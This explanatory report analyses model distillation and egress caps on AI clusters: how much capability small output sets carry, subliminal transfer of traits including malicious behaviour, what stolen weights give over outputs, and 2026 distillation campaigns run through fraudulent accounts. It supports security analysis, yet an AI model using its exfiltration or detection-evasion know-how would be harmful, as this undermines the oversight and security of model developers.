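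Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, are more sceptical about hiding the reasoning as a defense. They argue that researchers usually test such defenses straight after distillation, which assumes the attacker stops there. In their experiments, once both groups had gone through reinforcement learning, students trained on data easily obtained from current commercial APIs improved as much as students trained on the full hidden traces. They conclude that a defense probably fails if it leaks enough to reconstruct approximate traces.

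In both studies, reinforcement learning removed much of the advantage of exact traces, but the results differ on whether any of it remains. One study tested reasoning and the other tested cyber tasks, so both could be right. Reinforcement learning lets a student try many problems and strengthens whatever leads to correct answers, so the student can work out steps that its training text left out. This requires computing power and problems with checkable answers, both of which a well-funded developer has.

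This makes the compact version of a training set more valuable than it first appears. A company that removes the traces to fit under its cap may lose little if it continues training the student outside the enclave. But anyone who steals the compact set can also train a student further, and the theft takes half a day instead of six days.

### What the scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts how good a model will be from its size and the amount of data it learns from. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, fitted one for students. They trained models with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and each student learned only from its teacher's full probabilities. They measured quality by loss, which is lower the better a model predicts text. In words,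 their law is:

student's loss = teacher's loss + (difficulty of copying the teacher × student's shortfall)

The shortfall reflects the student's own limits:

shortfall = (*A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β)^γ

Here *N* is the number of parameters in the student, *D* is the number of tokens it learns from, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the experiments. A larger student or more data reduces the shortfall, with diminishing returns. With unlimited size and data, the student's loss equals the teacher's.

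A teacher with lower loss is harder to copy because it makes finer distinctions. In the formula, the difficulty of copying is 1 divided by the teacher's loss raised to a fitted power, times a correction that matters when the teacher is weak compared with the student. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

A calculation with round numbers shows how these parts interact. Suppose the fitted power is 2 and the teacher is strong enough for the correction to be ignored. A student with a shortfall of 2 and a teacher with a loss of 1.6 would end up with a loss of 1.6 + 2 / 1.6², or 2.38. The same sum for other combinations gives:

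| Teacher's loss | Loss of a student with shortfall 2 | Loss of a student with shortfall 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 2.50 | 2.25 |
| 1.6 | 2.38 | 1.99 |
| 1.2 | 2.59 | 1.89 |

These values are illustrative, not the ones Busbridge and colleagues fitted, but they reproduce the pattern in the experiments. The first student gets better when the teacher improves from 2.0 to 1.6, then gets worse when the teacher improves to 1.2. The second student, which is larger or has more data, gets better both times. Busbridge and colleagues call the first student's problem the capacity gap. Their fitted law predicted the measured losses to within about 1%.

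The capacity gap means that a company's best model isn't always the best teacher for a small student. A mid-sized teacher may do as well or better, and the company may be able to run it outside the enclave. Niklaus and colleagues similarly found that students trained on rewritten web pages gained little when the teacher grew beyond 1 billion parameters.

Busbridge and colleagues also compared distillation with ordinary pretraining on the same text. Distillation produced better students when data or computation was limited, as long as the teacher already existed or had other uses. With enough data, ordinary pretraining always caught up, though larger students needed more data for this. This kind of distillation reduces the time and data needed to train a student but doesn't raise the limit set by the student's size.

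The law covers bulk transfers, which a cap restricts well. Even in Anshumann and colleagues' compact form, at 36 bytes per token, the teacher's probabilities for 512 billion tokens would total about 18 TB and take 18 years to transfer under the reference cap. Those for 4 billion tokens would total 144 GB and take 53 days. The law does not apply to a set like the one in *s1*, because it predicts how well a student trained from scratch models web text. It has no term for skills the student already had, and those skills are why 1,000 examples can achieve so much.

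### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Inspecting a training set may not reveal what a student model will learn from it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues told a model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". They discarded any reply that was not a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the rest. The copy then named the owl as its favorite animal more than 60% of the time, up from about 12% before fine-tuning.

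The researchers repeated the experiment with teachers that had harmful traits. One had learned to write insecure code and, as a side effect, often gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. Students trained on its number lists sometimes gave malicious answers too, even after the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different starting models. The main exception was the pair GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which share a starting point. This suggests that the numbers affect only a model built like the teacher and don't contain a message about owls that any reader could decode.

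A toy model with two weights, *a* and *b*, shows why. Both weights start at zero. The model's preference for owls depends only on *a*, while its output on number prompts is *a* + *b*. Giving the teacher a preference for owls raises its *a* to 0.1, so its number output also rises to 0.1. A student that starts from the same two zeros is then trained to match that output. Training splits the correction between the weights that affect the output, so *a* and *b* each rise by 0.05. The student has learned half the teacher's preference for owls from number outputs alone. In a student whose number output did not depend on *a*, training would change only other weights, and the preference for owls would stay the same.

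Cloud and colleagues proved a general version of this. If the teacher is a slightly altered copy of the student's starting model, then a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. If Δ is the change that turned the starting model into the teacher, and *J* is the matrix that converts small changes in the weights into changes in the output, then the teacher's output differs from the student's by about *J*Δ, and training moves the student's weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The dot product of that direction with Δ is |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. The proof doesn't establish how far the student moves toward the teacher, and the distance could be tiny.

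A skill can pass this way too. In another of their experiments, a small network learned to recognise handwritten digits. A second network with the same starting weights then used images of random noise to learn to copy some of the first network's outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It went on to classify more than half of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. Hinton and colleagues' student also recognised a digit it had never seen, a 3, but it had learned from probabilities about digits.

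It is still uncertain how far this carries over to large models in practice. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect in language models to training with LoRA adapters. According to the paper, researchers have found the effect in OpenAI's models and in two small open models, from Alibaba and Google. OpenAI doesn't publish how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't check whether LoRA explains the most reliable results. If the LoRA explanation is right, a company that trains all of a student's weights should see a much weaker effect. The general mechanism would still hold, because the digit experiment didn't use a language model or LoRA.

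Yu and colleagues tested whether students inherit a trait in a more realistic setting. On 76 pairs of questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash was 45 percentage points more censored on topics sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched ones. Students trained on its financial reasoning showed no increase in censorship over their base model. Cloud and colleagues' theory predicts this because the students started from a different model than DeepSeek, but the test covers only one trait and one kind of data.

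A company's own student models are more exposed to this effect than outsiders' students, because they more often share a starting model with the teacher. Cloud and colleagues studied almost exactly the situation of a developer who makes several specialised copies of one base model and then merges their skills into another copy. The dataset can be as small as ten thousand lists of ten short numbers, which take up about half a megabyte and would leave the cluster in 16 seconds under the reference cap. So far, though, researchers have mostly shown language models passing on preferences and tendencies this way, rather than valuable skills.

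### Capability per byte

The experiments can be compared by how much traffic each would need. All sizes except the last assume 5,000 tokens per sample or attempt:

| Teacher output | Size | Time under the reference cap | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800,000 samples (*DeepSeek-R1*) | 16 GB | 6 days | 32-billion-parameter student reaches 72.6% on AIME'24 |
| 350,000 traces (Hugging Face) | 7 GB | 2.6 days | Roughly equals DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter student |
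| Scores for 5,120 attempts (Thinking Machines Lab) | 51 MB | 27 minutes | Student comes close to its teacher |
| 1,000 selected examples (*s1*) | 20 MB | 11 minutes | 26.7% becomes 50.0% on AIME'24 |
| 10,000 number lists (*Subliminal Learning*) | 0.5 MB | 16 seconds | Passes on a preference |

The first megabytes of teacher output raise a student's score far more per megabyte than later ones. The 20 MB in *s1* raised the score by 23 points, or a little over one point per megabyte. DeepSeek's student, a model of the same size and family, scored another 23 points higher with 16 GB, or about one point per 700 MB. The two studies used different teachers and slightly different versions of the student, so the ratio between these rates is rough, but it would have to be wrong by a factor of several hundred to change the conclusion.

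At the other extreme, the sampled probabilities in Anshumann and colleagues' largest experiment took up 3.6 TB and raised the student's average by about two points on a different set of benchmarks. Percentage points on different tests aren't equivalent, and broad pretraining gives a student abilities that no mathematics test measures. Even so, a cap is most effective at blocking pretraining corpora and large stores of probabilities, which tend to carry the least capability per byte, while small sets of selected problems with good solutions, which tend to carry the most, pass almost unnoticed.

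Small sets can be enough because developers select what goes into them. They use the teacher to solve hard problems, discard failures and duplicates, and keep what the student can't yet do, so each remaining byte teaches the student more. Every improvement in selection or compression makes the cap on outbound data less of an obstacle to the outputs, while the weights stay nearly the same size. A student trained on such a set gains only some of the teacher's capabilities, but those may be the ones someone wants.

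Tightening the cap can't correct the imbalance. Delaying 16 GB of post-training data for a year would require a cap of 44 MB a day, or about 11 million tokens. Delaying the 20 MB set for a year would require a cap of 55 KB a day, or about 14,000 tokens. A cluster that may have cost billions of dollars to build could then release fewer than three worked solutions a day, at the length assumed here.

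## What does a stolen set of weights give that outputs do not?

A thief who steals a model's weights has the whole model, including abilities that nobody has tried to use yet. Someone with only the outputs must train another model on those examples of what the original can do. The new model usually learns the original's reasoning skills fairly well, but it often misses rarer facts and does worse on long tasks.

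### The thief and the holder of outputs

| | Thief of the weights | Holder of the outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Has from the start | The exact model | Text or scores on the subjects the prompts covered |
| Still needs | Computers large enough to run it | A capable student and the computing power to train it |
| Later questions | Can ask the model anything | Needs access to the teacher again |
| Time under the reference cap | 1 year for 1 TB | 6 days for a 16 GB post-training set |

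The thief pays nothing for training but needs a lot of hardware to run the model. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 TB. According to the Tom's Hardware article *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, it needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 processors, and one recommended set-up uses 64 or more. A state or a large company could get these, but few individuals could. By contrast, a student model with 8 billion parameters runs on a single processor.

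Someone who steals the weights is beyond the company's monitoring and can also remove the safeguards trained into the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, that anyone with the weights can often easily reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. AISI was writing about models whose weights companies publish, but the same applies to stolen ones.

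A thief can also use a stolen model as a teacher without being limited by the company's cap. The model can provide full probabilities, hidden states and unabridged reasoning traces, and it can score a student's text at every step of on-policy distillation.

A file of outputs covers only the prompts somebody gave the model. Someone who queries the teacher directly has to work out which prompts will teach the student most. A thief who takes a company's finished training set benefits from its experts' choices but can't fill the gaps they left.

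Kimi K3 may be an example of such a gap. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on 41 tasks that required turning known browser flaws into working attacks. It averaged 32.2%, while the leading US models averaged 76.2% with their safeguards switched off. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 learned mostly from the outputs of Anthropic's models, whose public versions block advanced attack requests. CAISI describes its comparison as preliminary, and the explanation rests on an allegation by a US official. Even if the explanation is correct, it might not apply to text that a company generates inside its own enclave, where the public filters may be off.

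### How much of the model fits in a training set

Information theory gives a rough limit on how much of a teacher its text can carry. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information a model's weights can hold. They trained models on strings of random tokens, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them only by memorising them. They then calculated how much shorter the strings became when the trained model helped to compress them, and enlarged the dataset until the total saving stopped growing. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at about 25 million bits. Across the models they tested, the capacity was about 3.6 bits per parameter. For the reference model, this gives:

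capacity = 1 trillion parameters × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 450 GB

The 16 GB post-training set holds far less information. Compressing it tenfold, slightly less than Mistral 7B achieved on chatbot conversations, would shrink it to 1.6 GB. Anyone with a copy of the small model used for compression could rebuild the full text from that smaller file, so the text adds at most 1.6 GB of information to what the model already contains. The set can therefore carry at most 1.6 ÷ 450, or about 0.36%, of the information the teacher's weights can hold.

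Lower estimates of capacity make that share larger. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, or 0.7 bits for models stored at 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied a version of Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found about 0.8 bits. The training set could carry 0.64% of the teacher's capacity at 2 bits per parameter, and 1.8% at 0.7 bits.

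The estimate of 3.6 bits also comes from very small models. The random-string tests that Morris and colleagues list cover models of up to 6.86 million parameters, and the largest model in their study had 1.5 billion. Applying the estimate to a trillion-parameter model assumes that it still holds at about 150,000 times the size of the largest model in those tests.

A small share of a huge capacity can still be a lot of information. The compressed set contains 12.8 billion bits, and *Physics of Language Models* estimates that all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks comes to fewer than 14 billion bits. Much of a training set's information is only wording, so the set would hold less knowledge than this comparison suggests. But the student was trained on much of the same web data as the teacher, so the set doesn't need to supply that knowledge again. The relevant quantity is the knowledge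 the teacher holds and the student lacks, which nobody has measured for a frontier model.

Skills may need especially few bits. The method of long division fits on a page and works for any pair of numbers, but nobody can derive a university's founding year from other facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that such a year takes about 9 bits, even for a model that can guess the rough period.

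Li asked open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters about obscure facts, and accuracy rose steadily with size. Newer models knew no more than older ones of the same size. Reasoning is different because, by an estimate Li cites, the size a model needs for a given level of general ability halves about every three and a half months. A small student can therefore catch up with a large teacher's reasoning without having room for its facts. By Morris and colleagues' estimate, a student with 8 billion parameters can hold 3.6 GB, or 1/125 of the reference model's capacity. The missing facts matter less when the student has a search engine, since it can look up many of them.

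### Skills transfer better than facts

*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) found that imitation was mostly superficial. Open models trained on a commercial model's outputs copied its style, persona and way of following instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers who judged the answers had trouble telling the difference. The researchers pointed to the large gap between ChatGPT and LLaMA, the imitators' base model, and expected imitation to be easy between groups with equally good base models. The finding about facts has held up better than the one about problem solving, since base models have improved a great deal and models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs showed that problem solving can transfer.

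In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) separated facts from skills with an artificial test. A "fact" was a table of 100 random entries, each giving one digit for a pair of digits. A "skill" was solving a calculation with several branches, which requires returning to earlier results after finishing other steps. The student models had already learned 20 tables and could follow simple chains of lookups, but almost never solved branching calculations. One kind of teacher had learned five extra tables, and another had learned to handle branches.

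After on-policy distillation, students of the branching teacher solved 79% of calculations with structures they had never seen, compared with 0.7% for a control group. Students of the other teacher answered only 13% of questions about the new tables. The five tables contain about 1,660 bits, or 208 bytes, so the amount of information does not explain the low score.

Tang and Yang traced the failure to reverse KL, which weights each token by how often the student writes it. If the student gives the right answer a probability of 0.001, training multiplies the correction to that answer's score by 0.001, so the student hardly learns it. Forward KL uses the teacher's probabilities as weights and applies nearly the full correction. Switching to forward KL raised accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54% in one model and from 33% to 94% in another.

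The same pattern appeared with real questions. A teacher answered 85% of 809 questions about facts from 2026 correctly, but its student fell from 11% to 10%. A mathematics teacher that scored 44% raised its student from 17% to 24%. The most compact form of distillation, which sends one score per token, seems to transfer skills much better than facts. Ordinary training on plain text doesn't have this limitation, because it is a form of forward KL, but the text has to state the facts.

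Forward KL doesn't always help with facts, either. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, continued training a 1-billion-parameter student already trained on 4 trillion tokens. Adding a teacher's probabilities improved the student's reasoning but made it learn facts more slowly than from the text alone. The student could already recall 67% of the facts on which the teacher was most confident, but only 5% of those on which the teacher was least confident, so the teacher gave weak guidance on most of the facts the student had left to learn. Using the teacher's probabilities only where it was confident kept the improvement in reasoning and reduced factual recall by only one percentage point. Part of the problem is therefore the training method, which a skilled developer can change.

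### Large teachers and small students

Busbridge and colleagues' scaling law predicts that a very strong teacher can be worse for a weak student than a moderate one. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) supports this with experiments on reasoning traces, in which teachers with 671 billion and 235 billion parameters often produced worse students than one with 32 billion. DeepSeek-R1 was often a poor teacher for a 3-billion-parameter student, but a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be a poor match for a 14-billion-parameter student. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) attributes small models' difficulty to traces that are too long, too complex or too unfamiliar in style for them to absorb.

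It is less clear how much this capacity gap matters outside the lab. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) accepts that the gap exists but questions whether the usual tests reflect the conditions in which people use these models. A well-funded developer can also avoid much of the problem by training a larger student.

Someone who steals the weights can also adjust the teacher to suit small students before distillation begins. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes a method for doing this, which requires access to the teacher's weights. Someone who has only a finished training set can filter or rewrite it but can't change the model that generated it.

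Evidence on how well students handle unfamiliar material is mixed. *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?* (2026) compared how models and people respond to problems of varying difficulty. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with people was 0.64, while its students' correlation fell from 0.53 before distillation to 0.34 after it, a drop that was barely statistically significant. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) found a more favourable result in pretraining, where distillation improved students' predictions by up to 8.9% on text unlike the training data and up to 4.3% on text like it. Predicting text is much easier than completing an unfamiliar task, so this result doesn't rule out the weaknesses seen in reasoning students.

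### Long tasks

Small differences in reliability add up over a long task. Suppose a teacher gets each step right 99.9% of the time and a student 99% of the time, and neither can recover from a mistake. On 100-step tasks, the teacher succeeds 90% of the time and the student 37%, even though their scores on a test of single-step questions would differ by less than one percentage point.

Real agents can sometimes recover from mistakes, but a teacher's recordings rarely show how to recover from the mistakes a student makes. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026), researchers have therefore turned from collecting more recordings to getting the teacher's guidance on situations the student reaches by itself. Getting this guidance requires access to a live teacher.

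Even a live teacher's scores can be a poor guide. In *Capable Teacher, Myopic Scorer* (2026), the teacher could take over from a student that had gone off course and still finish the task, but its token-by-token scores did not discourage the student from delaying further. The teacher penalized the delay once it could refer to one of its own successful takeovers. A thief with the weights can run as many takeovers as his hardware allows, which is impossible with only saved outputs.

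*CoT-Proxy* (2026) describes a way for someone who holds outputs to get around part of this problem. In it, students that already reasoned well on single problems learned a teacher's approach to long tasks from its actions alone. The training examples left the reasoning blank, and a second term in the loss kept each student close to its original behaviour. If this works widely, recordings without reasoning, which take up little space, could pass on some of the ability that students most often lack.

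### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models give indirect evidence of how far a developer can get without the weights of the leading closed models. Some of their developers probably train on closed models' outputs, but as far as anyone knows, none of them have the weights.

For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not clearly better. The average gap between the two dates was four months, or six if the open model had to score strictly higher. Mozilla later estimated a lag of 4.4 months based on the length of tasks that models can complete. CAISI used its own mix of tests and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the US frontier, as Digital Watch reports in *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI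 evaluation*.

AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag covers only cyber skills. GLM-5.2, an open model from June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as a closed model released four months earlier. On simulated attacks against a whole network, its closest match was a model released nearly seven months earlier, which fits the evidence that long tasks are harder to learn. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the cyber lag at six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3.

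Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and finds that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. One possible reason, according to Epoch AI, is that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for public tests. Closed laboratories also keep some of their best models unreleased, so the frontier may be further ahead than these comparisons can measure.

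We can't tell from the lag how much distillation contributes, because open-model developers differ from the leading laboratories in other ways. Many are Chinese companies with excellent researchers but far fewer advanced chips. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes much of their progress as homegrown. It also quotes an estimate by Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, that their lag of three to six months could almost double without distillation. To test this, a company would have to train the same model with and without a stronger teacher, and none has published such a comparison for a frontier model.

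Events in late 2026 didn't settle the matter. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag might grow to nine months. But American laboratories had tightened their defences against distillation while the US government was restricting access to rented chips, so either could explain a longer lag. In December, a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka showed a much shorter lag. According to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, Kimi K3.1 Pro matched the score of a closed model released only 64 days earlier.

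### A near copy or a follower

A distilled student can be an adequate substitute for the original for someone who wants a particular skill. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) reports that students take on their teacher's strengths and weaknesses even when the two come from different model families. A teacher trained too narrowly on one subject produced a student that did well on that subject and badly on others, while a more balanced teacher produced a more balanced student. A buyer who needs financial analysis, or an attacker who needs one type of exploit, may not care that the student knows fewer obscure facts than the teacher.

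A distilled student can be called a follower because its teacher has to make each advance first. Hindustan Times compares Chinese developers to a water-skier, who may briefly go faster than the speedboat but never overtakes it. The leading American companies now use more than half of their computing resources for reinforcement learning and related methods, and a distilled student gets the results of that work much more cheaply.

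It is also uncertain how much new ability distillation creates. Tang and Yang cite studies in which a student, given enough attempts at each problem, did as well before on-policy distillation as after it. The training may only have helped the student find answers it could already reach. They also cite a contrary result from the Qwen team, where distillation increased the share of problems a student could solve in 64 attempts. In Tang and Yang's own experiments, students learned to solve branching calculations they had almost never solved before.

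After training on its teacher's outputs, a follower can continue with reinforcement learning, as the students in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments did. A thief who has the weights can do the same from a much better starting point, the frontier model itself.

But stolen weights go out of date. If open-weight models catch up in four to eight months, a thief who needs a year to copy the weights under the reference cap will probably have a model weaker than some that anyone can download. The theft would still be worthwhile if the model was well ahead of anything on the market or had abilities that public tests miss. An intruder who takes outputs gets less of the model, but sooner, and if he keeps his access, he can take another training set each time the company improves its teacher model.

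## Does a cap matter if the same model answers the public through an API?

Anyone can collect a public model's outputs by asking it questions, so an egress cap does little to contain that model's capabilities. During 2026, American AI companies accused Chinese competitors of doing this by sending millions of requests through fraudulent accounts. These outputs are large compared with a post-training set, but very small compared with the daily traffic of a busy API. The cap matters more for a model that the public can't query.

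### The campaigns disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (a request and the model's answer) with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million, and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers who run large pools of accounts. They mainly wanted Claude's skill at coding and using tools, and DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning. Google reported an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini models the same month, according to Lawfare.

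Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes much larger campaigns involving seven Chinese laboratories. Alibaba's campaign peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented Claude's answers to the customers as the work of its own model, Kimi. It kept at least some of the exchanges for training. Anthropic accuses DeepSeek of doing the same with some of its users' requests.

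On 30 September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a smaller operation aimed at the reasoning that the company hides from its customers. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* reports 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked the core of the operation to Moonshot but wasn't sure that all the operators belonged to the same group. Business Today's *ChatGPT copied to train Kimi AI* reports that a wider search found more than 15,000 users with similar prompts.

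The companies count exchanges, not bytes. If the average answer is 2,000 tokens long, which is an assumption, each exchange yields 8 KB of text:

| Accused party | Disclosed by | Exchanges | Text collected | Time under the reference cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax, Moonshot and DeepSeek | Anthropic, February | 16 million | 128 GB | 47 days |
| Alibaba, May to July | Anthropic, September | 151 million | 1.2 TB | 440 days |
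| Moonshot, May to July | Anthropic, September | 23 million | 184 GB | 67 days |
| DeepSeek, 14 days in July | Anthropic, September | 12.1 million | 97 GB | 35 days |
| Zhipu (Z.ai), 17 days in June and July | Anthropic, September | 3.4 million | 27 GB | 10 days |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Anthropic, September | 400,000 | 3.2 GB | 28 hours |
| Operators linked to Moonshot, two days in July | OpenAI, September | 16,000 | 128 MB | 1 hour |

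The February total comes to an eighth of the size of the reference weights, and Alibaba's campaign alone exceeds their full size. Both figures depend heavily on the assumed answer length. The February total would be 32 GB at 500 tokens per answer and 768 GB at 12,000 tokens, which is roughly the average for Nemotron 3 Nano's training samples.

The reference cap would have stopped Alibaba's campaign almost at once, since Alibaba needed about 24 GB on its busiest day, nine times the daily allowance. But a company with that cap couldn't serve the public either, and any cap high enough for a public API would also let the campaigns through. By the earlier estimate, OpenAI's API sends out about 8.6 TB of text a day. On a service of that size, Alibaba's busiest day would add 0.3% to the traffic, and the whole February total equals about 21 minutes of traffic.

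Limits on individual accounts work better, but the operators spread their requests across many accounts. The February campaigns averaged about 670 exchanges per account, or 5 MB of text. The July requests to OpenAI averaged about four per user over two days, fewer than many ordinary customers send in an hour.

The number of exchanges overstates how much training data the developers obtained. Zhipu used most of one batch of 3 million to clean data it had already collected. OpenAI said the requests it counted were "not necessarily successful" and gave no success rate. Still, DeepSeek trained its student models on about 800,000 samples, and the February campaigns would have produced that many usable samples even if only one exchange in twenty was usable. Anthropic reports from its own research that a student model can improve significantly with fewer exchanges than these developers collected,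 though it gives no figures.

### Warnings, threats and the law

The White House took up the accusations on 23 April. In a memo to federal agencies, its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that the gains from distillation compound, because a better model can help its developers build the next one. Lawfare doubted that the White House's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

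The NSA, CISA and FBI followed in September with *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' strategy rather than a supplement to it. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of producing the distilled data.

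Some details of the warning are hard to reconcile with other facts. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, about seven months after DeepSeek released R1. The agencies may mean later updates of R1 and V3. They also report that Moonshot took significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic wrote that the campaigns it had attributed since February targeted its Opus models. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic lacked. These discrepancies don't undermine the main accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists of models.

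Distillation itself is not illegal, according to a November 2026 Reuters investigation published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Distilling a closed model usually breaks the owner's terms of service, and using stolen payment cards or login details to do it is a crime. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote in July that when covert distillation amounts to theft of intellectual property, "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List restricts exports of American technology to the organisations on it. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that Anthropic wants Congress to outlaw industrial-scale distillation and treat it as seriously as breaches of the export controls on AI chips.

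### Denials and objections

Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was "too early" to tell whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models. The dates partly support Moonshot's denial, because it released Kimi K3 on 16 July, eight days before the surge of requests that OpenAI later disclosed. Only the low-volume activity earlier in July could have contributed to that release, though the surge could have helped a later model.

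China's government rejects the accusations. It has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations as a pretext for holding back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Chinese regulators responded more mildly when US Commerce Department officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July. A US official told Reuters that the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

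Many people in the American industry also regard distillation as normal. Elon Musk called it "standard practice" in court when OpenAI's lawyer asked whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. According to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, using closed APIs for distillation has always been a grey area. NVIDIA's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open-weight models, and the research institute Ai2 trained its Olmo models on the outputs of both open and closed models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, writes that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, finds it ironic that companies that trained their models on other people's writing now complain of being copied.

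These examples differ in whether the model's developer gave permission. Developers who publish a model's weights have usually chosen to let others build on it, while OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' outputs. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry group Frontier Model Forum, judges distillation by whether it was authorized. Under that rule, NVIDIA's use of open models is acceptable, and xAI's use of a closed one needs the same scrutiny as Moonshot's. Permission matters legally but has hardly any bearing on the cap, because the text carries the same capabilities with or without it.

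The scale of distillation is also disputed. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab told Thorbecke that the idea that every grey-market account is used for distillation is probably overblown, since students and professors in China use them too. Anthropic itself found resellers who mixed distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. It attributes the campaigns to specific companies with high confidence, based on network addresses, request metadata and information from other firms. But outsiders can't check those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

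Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They describe researchers using American models to write training examples and companies selling software that automates the work. This doesn't confirm Anthropic's counts, but it makes it hard to argue that the practice is rare. Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, testified to the US Senate in April that there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his AI laboratory from distilling other companies' models, which suggests that someone there had considered it.

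### Defenses at the API

A company that serves the public has to look at who is asking and what they ask for, as well as each account's total traffic. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists warning signs from the agencies' advice, such as accounts that run day and night, new subscriptions that quickly reach their usage limit, and groups of accounts that act in sync.

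Closing accounts one at a time achieves little. Anthropic found a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when it banned Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together, and it can require users to prove their identity. Such checks can reduce customers' trust. Anthropic had to withdraw hidden code that tracked the location of Claude Code users after critics called it an invasion of privacy, as Thorbecke describes.

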